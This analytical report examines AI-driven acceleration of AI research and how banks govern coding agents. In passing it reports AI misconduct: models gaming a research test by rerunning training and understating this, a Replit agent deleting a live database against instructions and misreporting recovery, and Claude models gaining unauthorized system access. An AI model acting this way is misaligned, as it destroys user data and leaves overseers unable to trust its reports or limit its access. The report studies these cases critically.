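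Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the agents' method may work mainly in the test.

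*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch, in which models had to invent a post-training method that matched one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives a corresponding figure of 2% for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

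Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Epoch thinks this was probably reward hacking. If so, a habit that training on automatic scores can produce carries over to research along with the useful skills, and people have to check the agents' conclusions.

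Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data did better but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to but gave up after several failed experiments. So a lack of ideas was only part of the agents' trouble. However, Epoch has tested only one method so far and expects the scores to rise.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer an answer like their own, but they knew the problems better than any other reviewers would have.

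Anthropic has tried to measure models' judgment on its researchers' real work. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which acted as judge and knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more than half the time overall only if researchers were off course in more than two thirds of cases.

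### The limit from work that agents don't speed up

The arithmetic that limits a software team also limits a research team. If agents speed up a share *p* of the researchers' time by a factor of *s*, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose agents speed up 40% of the work tenfold. That part then takes 4% of the original total time and the rest still takes 60%, so the whole takes 64% and researchers work 1.56 times as fast.

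| Share of the work sped up | That part is 10 times as fast | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The 40% is an assumption. None of Anthropic's published percentages can replace it, because *p* is the share of researchers' time the work took before agents sped it up. If writing code took 40% of their time, an agent that writes 90% of the code affects at most that 40%.

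The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Thomas Kwa of METR has modeled what an eightfold increase in code implies. If coding once took half of researchers' time and every project still needed the same proportion of other work, the amount of useful code could at most double, even if coding took no time. Either much of Anthropic's extra code has little value, or researchers have changed how they work. They might test ten ideas instead of spending a week working out which one is best. In that case the gain could be larger than the formula allows. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

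### Compute as a second limit

Researchers who code faster still have to wait for their experiments to run. Suppose the code for an experiment takes two days to write, the training runs take five, and interpreting the results takes one. An agent that writes the code ten times as fast reduces the total from 8 days to 6.2. The researcher can use the waiting time to prepare other experiments, but if every chip is busy, those can't start until chips are free.

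OpenAI's experience in August suggests that researchers usually have more experiments to run than chips to run them on. The company restricted experiments on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to those models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Estimates differ on how much faster work would speed up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that AI progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. It puts the required speedup at around eightfold in the AI Futures Project's model and around 40-fold in Anthropic's own estimate. If progress follows a power law in the speed of work, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would speed up progress by a different amount under each of these figures.

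| Speed of work needed to double progress | Progress if people work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times |

Agents can also ease the compute limit by speeding up training code. If the code runs twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Anthropic's test suggests that models are good at speeding up such code, although the gain is probably much smaller on code that experts have already tuned.

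### Measured acceleration and Anthropic's threshold

The best outside evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They were not paid but received free tokens, which they used mostly for data analysis.

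METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A possible reason for the difference is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was.

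METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution the pace would have been 1.18, so the recent increase in AI's help made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If the new pace is 1.4 instead, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.3. These factors leave out the help AI was already giving before October 2025.

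*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. This is evidence against a tight compute limit so far. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The findings also rely heavily on tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to train for.

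Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it added that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may soon meet its threshold.

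METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The estimate of 1.97 has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't be distinguished from the threshold of 2, and deciding whether the threshold has been crossed depends heavily on the judgment of the company that applies it. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for research automation as not reached.

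### What customers' money adds

AI developers would build coding agents for themselves even without customers. Claude Code began as an internal tool, and Anthropic now gives its own staff tokens worth more than their pay. Customers' money therefore affects how good those agents become and how many chips researchers have, rather than whether the agents exist.

Further improvement at ordinary coding would, by itself, speed up AI research only slightly. In the example where coding is 40% of the work, an agent that makes coding ten times as fast gives an overall speedup of 1.56. An agent that reduced coding time to zero would give 1.67, only 7% more. Extending the tenfold gain to 60% of the work would raise the speedup to 2.17, or 39% more. Customers pay for some of the skills needed to cover that additional work, such as keeping complicated systems running and planning long projects. But they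 have no use for an agent that invents training methods, and few need one that writes code for serving a frontier model, so developers have to pursue those abilities for their own reasons.

Enterprise spending on coding agents contributes more to AI research by paying for compute than by improving coding skill. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. Suppose Anthropic would have had half as much compute for research without its coding revenue. If doubling both the speed of work and the compute doubles progress, the three estimates in the compute table imply that halving the compute would slow progress by 33% to 43%. This is a rough figure for one company, and rivals would have used many of the chips Anthropic gave up, but it is several times the 7% that perfect commercial coding would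 add.

Coding customers therefore contribute mostly money to AI research, and AI companies could buy the same chips with any other customer's money. A bank that pays for a chatbot to answer its employees' questions also helps fund research on autonomous AI, even if it never lets an agent access an account.

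## How banks and other regulated firms use coding agents

Banks have more reason than most companies to be careful with software, because a faulty change can lose customers' money, and regulators may then ask who approved it. If cautious buyers hold back autonomous AI, the effect should be visible in what banks let coding agents do.

### What named banks have deployed

Several large banks routinely use AI coding tools, but under different limits. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) compares four of these banks. Citigroup (Citi) has published the most detail about an agent.

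| Bank and tool | Scale | Main limit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi: Devin, an agent made by Cognition | About 14,000 engineers by October 2026 | Agents can't deploy code | Routine use |
| Goldman Sachs: Claude Code and GitHub's tools | Technical staff | Mostly closed to bankers and traders | Routine use after a wider trial |
| Goldman Sachs: Devin | 12,000 developers expected | Not yet released to all developers | Test, begun by 2025 |
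| Deutsche Bank: coding assistants | More than 15,000 developers | Developers answer for the code they commit | Routine use |
| BNY: Eliza, its own AI platform | More than 400 AI-enabled solutions | Staff build on a platform the bank controls | Routine use |

The Japanese bank MUFG has built its own alternative to Claude Code. Deutsche Bank's assistants may include simple code completion, so its 15,000 developers may not all be using agents.

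Citi has so far given a coding agent to fewer developers than it announced. American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers* describes the start of the project in July 2025. Fifteen months later, about a third of that number had the coding agent Devin, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026*. That is still one of the largest known agent deployments at a bank.

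The results are harder to judge. Citi's chief technology officer, David Griffiths, estimated that regular users of GitHub Copilot became 5% to 15% more productive, while Devin did certain tasks two to 20 times as fast. The second range covers tasks that suit the agent, so it is a poor guide to the time a developer saves over a whole week. WWT's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which gives the seller's own figures, reports that one customer fixed security flaws 20 times as fast with Devin, while another saved 5% to 10% of its developers' total time by using it for such fixes.

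Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors that spending on technology vendors had fallen 30% in a year, and that Devin was helping the bank keep more work in-house. Citi could also have cut that spending by ending projects or hiring programmers. Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, projected the $1.5 billion in savings, and Citi has reported no such figure. Wu also says customers get back an average of about 12 times what they spend. If both numbers applied to Citi, it would be paying Cognition $125 million a year, or about $740 a month for each of the 14,000 engineers. That is several times Anthropic's average for Claude Code. Citi's engineers may run many agents at once, or the two figures may not both apply to Citi.

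Goldman has moved more slowly with its most autonomous tools. It was testing Devin in 2025, and American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (June 2026) still described the bank's autonomous software engineering program as a pilot.

By November 2026, Goldman had also restricted Claude Code and GitHub's tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. It had previously encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, and they built hundreds, for example to monitor clients' trades. Butcher, in *As Goldman Sachs restricts vibe coding, developers express how annoying it is*, reports that engineers had to make these applications safe for general use. A developer at JPMorgan described the same problem there, saying that colleagues outside technology left out the "boring stuff", such as checking who a user is and which data that person may see.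 Butcher's sources are anonymous engineers, who have an interest in keeping programming to themselves, but the missing steps they list are specific and plausible.

Goldman's caution probably reduced the number of people using agents at the bank. It is probably sincere, because Anthropic's prospectus lists Goldman as an underwriter of its share sale, which gave the bank a reason to want Claude Code to sell well. But Goldman let the people best able to check the results keep the tools, and its public statement doesn't limit how long an engineer's agent may work alone.

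There is less evidence from other regulated industries. The drug company Sanofi used Cursor widely enough that it objected to a fivefold price rise. Healthcare, telecom and public-sector customers helped Anthropic design new data controls in 2026, which shows that they wanted its models but not how many of their developers use agents.

### How one change gets through a bank

Suppose a Citi developer wants to upgrade a software library, a piece of shared code that many of the bank's programs use. American Banker describes the process, which has five steps:

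1. The developer tells Devin which library to upgrade.
2. Devin reads all the code in the repository and works out which files need to change. It can draw only on Citi's internal code, not on code from the web.
3. It tests the likely effects and presents its findings to a person for approval.
4. It writes the changes and documents them.
5. The changes go through automated tests and human review before the developer accepts them.

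The code moves toward release only after that, and Griffiths says that Citi does not let agents deploy anything. Companies commonly install a change on a few machines first, watch for errors, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. Suppose the library is part of a system that handles 100,000 payments an hour, and the upgrade makes 1% of them fail. If the bank released the upgrade everywhere and noticed the problem after an hour, 1,000 payments would fail, compared with ten if it sent only 1% of payments through the new version.

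This process lets a cautious firm buy agents that work autonomously. A person approves the plan and later the finished change, whether the work in between takes the agent one minute or a whole day. Because Citi limits the consequences of what the agent does, it doesn't need to limit how much work the agent does alone. If next year's agent can handle a much larger upgrade, the bank can use it without loosening its controls.

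The process also focuses people's attention where they are most likely to object, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions.

Citi started with simple work. Griffiths said he would not ask the agent to build a complicated feature from start to finish, though he thought the technology might get there. Citi set this limit because of what the agent could do at the time, and expected to relax it. Griffiths also claimed that an agent gives the same result every time, unlike a hundred developers. That is too strong, because a language model's output is partly random. An agent may produce more uniform work than a large team, but the tests and the reviewer are there to catch inconsistent results.

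An agent that approves loans has no comparable waiting stage, because each decision takes effect as soon as the applicant receives it. A bank can start with 1% of applications, but the agent may still wrongly refuse some of those applicants, and switching it off does not undo the refusals. A person could check every decision first, but that might take nearly as long as making it. The bank also has no test to run, because it may not learn for years whether a loan was good. The problem is worse for an agent that answers patients, since a patient may act on wrong advice within minutes.

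A coding agent differs from an agent that decides on loans itself more in where its output goes than in its technology. A coding agent can write the program that decides on loans, and a mistake in that program will affect every applicant once the bank releases it. The coding agent is safer only because people have a chance to find the mistake before release.

### The rules

US regulators have so far kept agents out of their main guidance on models. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced guidance from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The bulletin excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

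A coding agent would hardly fit that definition anyway, because it produces code instead of estimates. But if Devin rewrites the program that estimates whether applicants will repay, that program is still a model covered by the guidance.

The guidance also deliberately sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it does not by itself bring criticism from supervisors. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that examiners can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote directing banks to rely on their own governance to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance leaves out. In practice, a US bank largely writes its own rules for coding agents and has to be able to defend them.

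Supervisors have since become more interested in how banks use AI:

- By June 2026, they were asking about it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).
- In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes them.
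- In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cited six people who said that regulators were doing more to contain AI risks.

The fullest federal document is the OCC's framework for examiners (2026), which uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI. It covers testing, outside suppliers, audit records and two kinds of human control. A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can step in. The framework's list of uses, which is not exhaustive, includes credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, but not software development. Most of its examples involve an agent's action reaching a customer directly.

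Some officials want stricter rules. State attorneys general have asked Congress to act on AI in finance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks. Neither proposal is specifically about coding agents.

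The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Technical standards under the act also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it. A developer who gives an agent a task has requested the change, so a European bank needs somebody else to approve the result before release.

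Both the EU act and the American guidance allow a bank to let an agent work unattended until it has a change to propose. A law requiring a person to approve every file edit would limit autonomy much more, but lawmakers have had little reason to write one because a bad edit doesn't harm customers unless it is released.

The EU act also requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how they would stop using any that support critical functions. An AI developer's contract terms therefore concern a bank's compliance staff as well as its engineers.

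### The dispute over stored data

In 2026, the most visible conflict between Anthropic and its regulated customers was over who stores their data. Anthropic had agreed with many of these firms not to store any text they sent to Claude or received from it. Coding agents send Claude a lot of text, including the firms' source code.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping this text for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the rule applies on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Microsoft immediately restricted its employees' access to Fable 5, the generally available model in this class, according to a Verge report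 cited in Runtime's *Anthropic's Fable a cautionary tale*.

Anthropic had a safety reason for its retention rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts. A program that checks each conversation separately and then discards it can miss the pattern. Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention.

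Anthropic did lose some business. In *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said he thought data retention rules had hampered Fable's adoption. The article attributes those rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic presents them as its own policy. The government had also limited Fable 5's rollout in June, and the model cost more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's own Opus 5, which overtook it in business spending within weeks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus also discusses Fable's retention problem, but the published figures can't separate the effect of the rules from that of price.

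Anthropic's solution, announced in September, keeps the stored text in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys the customer controls. Anthropic's software still scans the text for signs of misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to see the text. More than 100 customers helped design the system, including a group to which the security chiefs of Goldman, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo belong. Eligible customers got zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep their prompts and responses on their own servers. Health companies that use Claude under US medical privacy agreements still have to check which configurations they may use, according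 to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Regulated buyers evidently have influence, since they got one of the largest AI developers to redesign a safeguard in less than six months. But they used that influence to keep control of their data. Anthropic says the new controls don't change the model's behavior, price or usage limits, so an agent can work alone for as long as before.

The buyers' caution may have weakened one kind of oversight. Anthropic wanted stored records partly to detect agents that misbehave on their own, but it gave up those records for eligible customers during the interim period. Under the final design, the customer's staff decide how to respond to a warning. They know their own systems better than Anthropic does, but they can't compare the warning with those at other companies.

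The dispute also affected only the newest models. A bank that refused Fable 5 could keep using Claude Code with Opus 5 on its old terms. Anthropic has been encouraging banks to give agents more freedom. Its head of banking told a New York conference in June that the future was agents working autonomously alongside employees, according to *Stop prompting, start delegating* (Ni, 2026).

### When agents can reach live systems

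Release controls work only if the agent can't get around them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, after he had told it in writing to make no more changes. The agent wrongly said that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. No reviewer could have stopped the deletion, because the agent had permission to alter the live data without proposing a change to the code.

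Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but not change the code.

Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025. According to press reports, its agent Kiro deleted and recreated the environment for a service that shows cloud customers their costs, taking it down for 13 hours in one region. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. That is probably true, but an agent trying to finish its task may delete a whole environment in a situation where an engineer with the same access might never think of doing so. After the outage, Amazon required a second person to approve access to live systems.

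Neither company is a bank, but a rule like Citi's would have prevented both incidents if the companies had enforced it through permissions. Lemkin found that a written instruction is not enough, so the agent must lack the password or access rights it would need to break the rule. This is hard to arrange because agents often run with their user's rights, and an engineer who repairs live systems at night needs rights that an agent should not have.

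On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and said it planned an independent review with METR. Restricting an agent's access rights is a weaker defense if the agent can get into systems it was never meant to reach, so banks also need to monitor what it does while it runs.

All of these responses limited what agents could access or added a check before an irreversible action. Agents could still run unattended for long periods, and the changes arguably made such runs easier to accept, since an agent that can't access live data needs less supervision.

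### Whether review keeps its value

A bank's process depends most heavily on its code reviewers. Agents can overload them, as they do in other software teams, but the greater danger for a bank is that reviewers will keep up by checking code less carefully.

Suppose a bank merges 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them have a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80% of those faults. Ten faulty changes would then get through each month.

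| | Changes a month | With a serious fault | Share caught | Faults released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Three times as many changes, same care | 3,000 | 150 | 80% | 30 |
| Three times as many changes, less care | 3,000 | 150 | 60% | 60 |
| Same care, plus an automated reviewer | 3,000 | 150 | 87% | 20 |

The last row assumes that the automated reviewer finds a third of the faults people miss, roughly what Anthropic found when it tested its own reviewer on past incidents. To get back to ten, the bank would have to catch 93% of the faults, or use agents that make serious mistakes in only 1.7% of their changes.

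As the amount of code grows, review of the same quality still helps, but it protects the bank less. Deutsche Bank's rule that developers are responsible for the code they commit gives them a reason to be careful but no more time to review it.

Reviewers still reject many of the changes that agents propose. WWT reports that customers merged 67% of Devin's proposed changes, up from 34% a year earlier. Some of the other third may have been duplicates or abandoned experiments, but a reviewer who rejects one change in three is clearly reading them. The risk that reviewers miss problems may grow as agents improve, because if 97% of changes are fine, a reviewer will find it hard to read the hundredth as closely as the first.

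American Banker's *#37 How Citi's CIO scaled AI to 182,000 workers* reports 1.5 million automated code reviews at Citi, up from 740,000 in the summer of 2025, and 100,000 hours saved a week. These figures are hard to reconcile. The increase comes to about 16,500 reviews a week, so each would have to save about six hours, far longer than an ordinary review takes. The estimate of hours saved may include other tools. The number of reviews is easier to believe, and it means that code written by a program at Citi is often checked by a program first.

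Automated review could make up for much of the lost human attention if it catches mistakes that the coding agent misses. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may misread the requirements the same way twice. A bank could reduce this risk by using another company's model as the reviewer and reserving human review for changes to payments, credit decisions and access rights. Staged release helps with faults that cause visible errors, but it does little about a slightly wrong interest calculation or a hidden security hole, which could go unnoticed for months. Banks most need careful human review for these less visible faults.

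## Whether caution in other sectors slows autonomous AI

A cautious bank can buy coding agents that work alone because it reviews their code before release. Few firms have an equivalent check for agents that answer customers or decide insurance claims, so caution is more likely to make firms buy fewer of those agents. How much this slows autonomous AI depends on how much revenue AI developers lose and when they would have needed it.

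### How far agents have spread outside software

Software is not far ahead of other work in the number of firms using agents. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about where their organizations used agents at scale. The table pairs their results, listed in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, with the closest categories in Menlo's spending estimates, as reported by SaaStr.

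| Business function | Organizations using agents at scale | Yearly spending on AI applications |
|---|---|---|
| IT | 12% | $1.6 billion |
| Software engineering | 10% | $34.0 billion |
| Service operations | 9% | $2.7 billion |
| Marketing and sales | 8% | $2.6 billion |
| Human resources | 7% | $0.9 billion |

Legal and compliance work, corporate finance and supply chain management are at 5% each, and manufacturing is at 3%.

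The 10% figure for software engineering is probably too low, because about 20% of respondents to the same survey said their organizations had scaled coding agents. But even at 20%, each percentage point of adoption corresponds to $1.7 billion of spending on coding, compared with $0.3 billion in customer service. Software stands out mainly for how much firms spend after adopting agents.

Talkdesk, which sells customer service software, found that 98% of organizations had deployed AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, but only 15% had agents that worked across departments to resolve a request completely, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience* (2026).

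Customer service organizations are willing to pay for AI, but people still do most of their work. Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders in July and August 2026, and *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of their organizations had achieved the return they expected from AI. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% had cut human staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If the organizations were of similar size and the rest cut nobody, AI had replaced about 3.5% of their combined staff. Yet Gartner's spring survey found that service leaders' AI spending had surged while their total budgets barely grew, according to *AI spend by customer service surges* (Gibson, 2026).

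Law and healthcare are also keener to buy AI than their reputation suggests. a16z ranks them with technology as the industries most eager to adopt it. Menlo Ventures estimates annual spending on healthcare applications at $3.7 billion, more than on customer service, even excluding AI developers' own products. But an industry can spend heavily on AI and still be very cautious about autonomy. A hospital might spend a lot on software that drafts doctors' notes but refuse to let an agent advise patients.

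OpenAI's data show agents spreading fast from a small base. Its *Enterprise signals* reports that between February and the summer of 2026, the number of people using Codex each week at OpenAI's enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and 5-fold in engineering. A large multiple can mean few added users when the base is small. If 100 lawyers and 100,000 engineers used Codex in February, growth at those rates would have added 10,700 lawyers and 400,000 engineers. A more useful figure is the share of Codex's five million weekly users who aren't developers, which The Next Web reports was roughly 20%.

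Caution also varies within industries. OpenAI found that customers in the top 10% by tokens per user generated 8.3 times as many tokens per person as typical customers in June, up from 2.6 times in January. Typical firms used similar amounts whatever their industry, so a typical technology company's use may be closer to a typical insurer's than to that of the heaviest users in its own field.

### Why firms hold back

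Gartner predicted in June 2025 that firms would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). No count of actual cancellations exists to test this forecast. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually sold them. Some of the cancelled projects will therefore be relabeled chatbots, and cancelling those has nothing to do with fear of autonomy.

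Surveys by companies that sell agents cite both practical problems and risk as concerns. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* lists problems with integrating agents into existing systems (46%), access to good data (42%) and getting staff to change how they work (39%). CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 senior executives, whose top concerns were security, integration and reliability (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). In a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, the share of enterprises with agents in regular use rose from 40% to 71% in a year, but most agents still needed a person to finish the job.

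Some of the pressure comes from the firms' own customers. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 people, 87% considered access to a human essential when a company uses generative AI for support, according to *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026). Half said AI made their dealings with companies easier, so many want both AI and access to a human.

Only part of this slowness is caution. A firm might be willing to let an agent run unattended but be unable to connect it to a 20-year-old billing system. Better agents may solve that problem, but they can't remove a bank's duty to explain why it refused a loan. Both obstacles reduce developers' revenue today, but sales delayed by integration problems are more likely to happen later than sales held back by such duties.

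Cautious industries plan to spend more on AI. In the McKinsey survey, 60% of respondents expected their organizations to increase AI investment over the next year, and respondents in pharmaceuticals, insurance and banking were the most likely to expect an increase.

### What caution costs developers now

A simple model separates the ways in which business customers pay for autonomous AI:

*M* = *aC* + *bO* + *K*

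*M* is the money available for developing more autonomous models, *C* is spending on coding, and *O* is all other business spending on AI. After paying their other costs, developers put a fraction *a* of *C* and a fraction *b* of *O* into this work. *K* is money from investors and lenders, which depends on how much revenue they expect from both kinds of customers.

By Menlo's figures, businesses spend $18.3 billion a year on applications other than coding and chatbots. If caution halved that spending, the $176.8 billion total would fall by $9.2 billion, or about 5%. If *a* and *b* are equal, customers' direct contribution to *M* would also fall by about 5%.

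The loss to AI developers would probably be smaller than that. Much of the $18.3 billion goes first to companies such as ServiceNow, which has 91% of AI application spending in IT, and they pass on only part of it to the developers whose models they use. Even if the full $9.2 billion lost would have gone into building models, it is only 9% of the $102.5 billion a year that developers spend on this, according to a Menlo estimate reported by 岳.

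However, Menlo's breakdown by use covers only applications. No published figure divides the other $99.5 billion by use, and that money could pay for an insurer's in-house claims agent or a coding agent. Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that applications took more than half of business spending that year, but their share is now 44%, so outsiders can't classify most of the spending. Even among buyers, Gartner found that roughly 11% of organizations did not know what their own function spent on AI in 2025.

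The effect of halving depends heavily on what that money buys.

| What caution cuts in half | Lost spending | Share of $176.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Applications other than coding and chatbots | $9.2 billion | 5% |
| The same, plus half of the spending outside applications | $34.0 billion | 19% |
| Everything except products sold for coding | $71.4 billion | 40% |

The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that nobody uses direct model access for coding and that cautious firms would halve even their use of chatbots. But the range is so wide that the 5% figure alone isn't enough to conclude that caution in other sectors is unimportant.

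Halving today's spending also doesn't quite test the claim that caution slows autonomous AI, because that claim concerns money that caution has already kept firms from spending, which Menlo's totals don't include. Menlo gives $19 billion for all applications in 2025. Subtracting coding and chatbots leaves roughly $6.3 billion, so spending on the other applications nearly tripled in a year. If it had grown 7.7-fold, as coding did, it would have reached about $48 billion, and businesses would be spending about $30 billion more on AI, or 17% of the current total. This is an upper estimate of the spending that caution prevented in these applications, because integration problems and weaker products also held back growth.

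A 17% increase in revenue would not have sped up research by 17%. While chips are scarce, caution in other industries may even leave more chips for researchers.

### Why future investment depends on cautious firms

Caution elsewhere has a much larger potential effect on *K*, because Anthropic's valuation and compute commitments depend on future sales well beyond coding.

Suppose investors expect Anthropic to have $345 billion in revenue in 2030, the low end of what PitchBook thought a $965 billion valuation required, and that a third of it, $115 billion, comes from coding. That third is more than three times what businesses now spend on all coding products. If lasting caution in other sectors halved the remaining $230 billion, expected revenue would fall by a third. At 48 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, Anthropic could then afford $110 billion of compute a year instead of $166 billion.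 It has already agreed to pay slightly more than $110 billion a year on average through 2030, so it could not afford to order more.

In this example, the same halving that removes 5% of today's spending therefore removes a third of expected revenue. The fraction depends on the assumed split, but investors could ignore the rest only if coding's share were very large.

Companies outside the largest technology firms are spending heavily on AI, but their profit margins have not risen, according to *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026), by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In June, Slok argued that the value of AI companies depends entirely on the promise that those margins will eventually rise. He expects software firms to benefit almost at once, but thinks that banking, healthcare, law, manufacturing and many other sectors could take far longer because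 they must redesign their processes first. If the gains take five years instead of five months, he expects a painful fall in share prices.

Profit margins are a poor measure of whether AI is worth buying. If every insurer handles claims more cheaply and competition forces prices down, customers benefit and margins stay flat. Slok also notes that healthcare margins have halved since 2015, but most of those years came before companies used generative AI. Still, investors watch margins, and a buyer that can't see a return may cut its AI budget even if its customers are better off.

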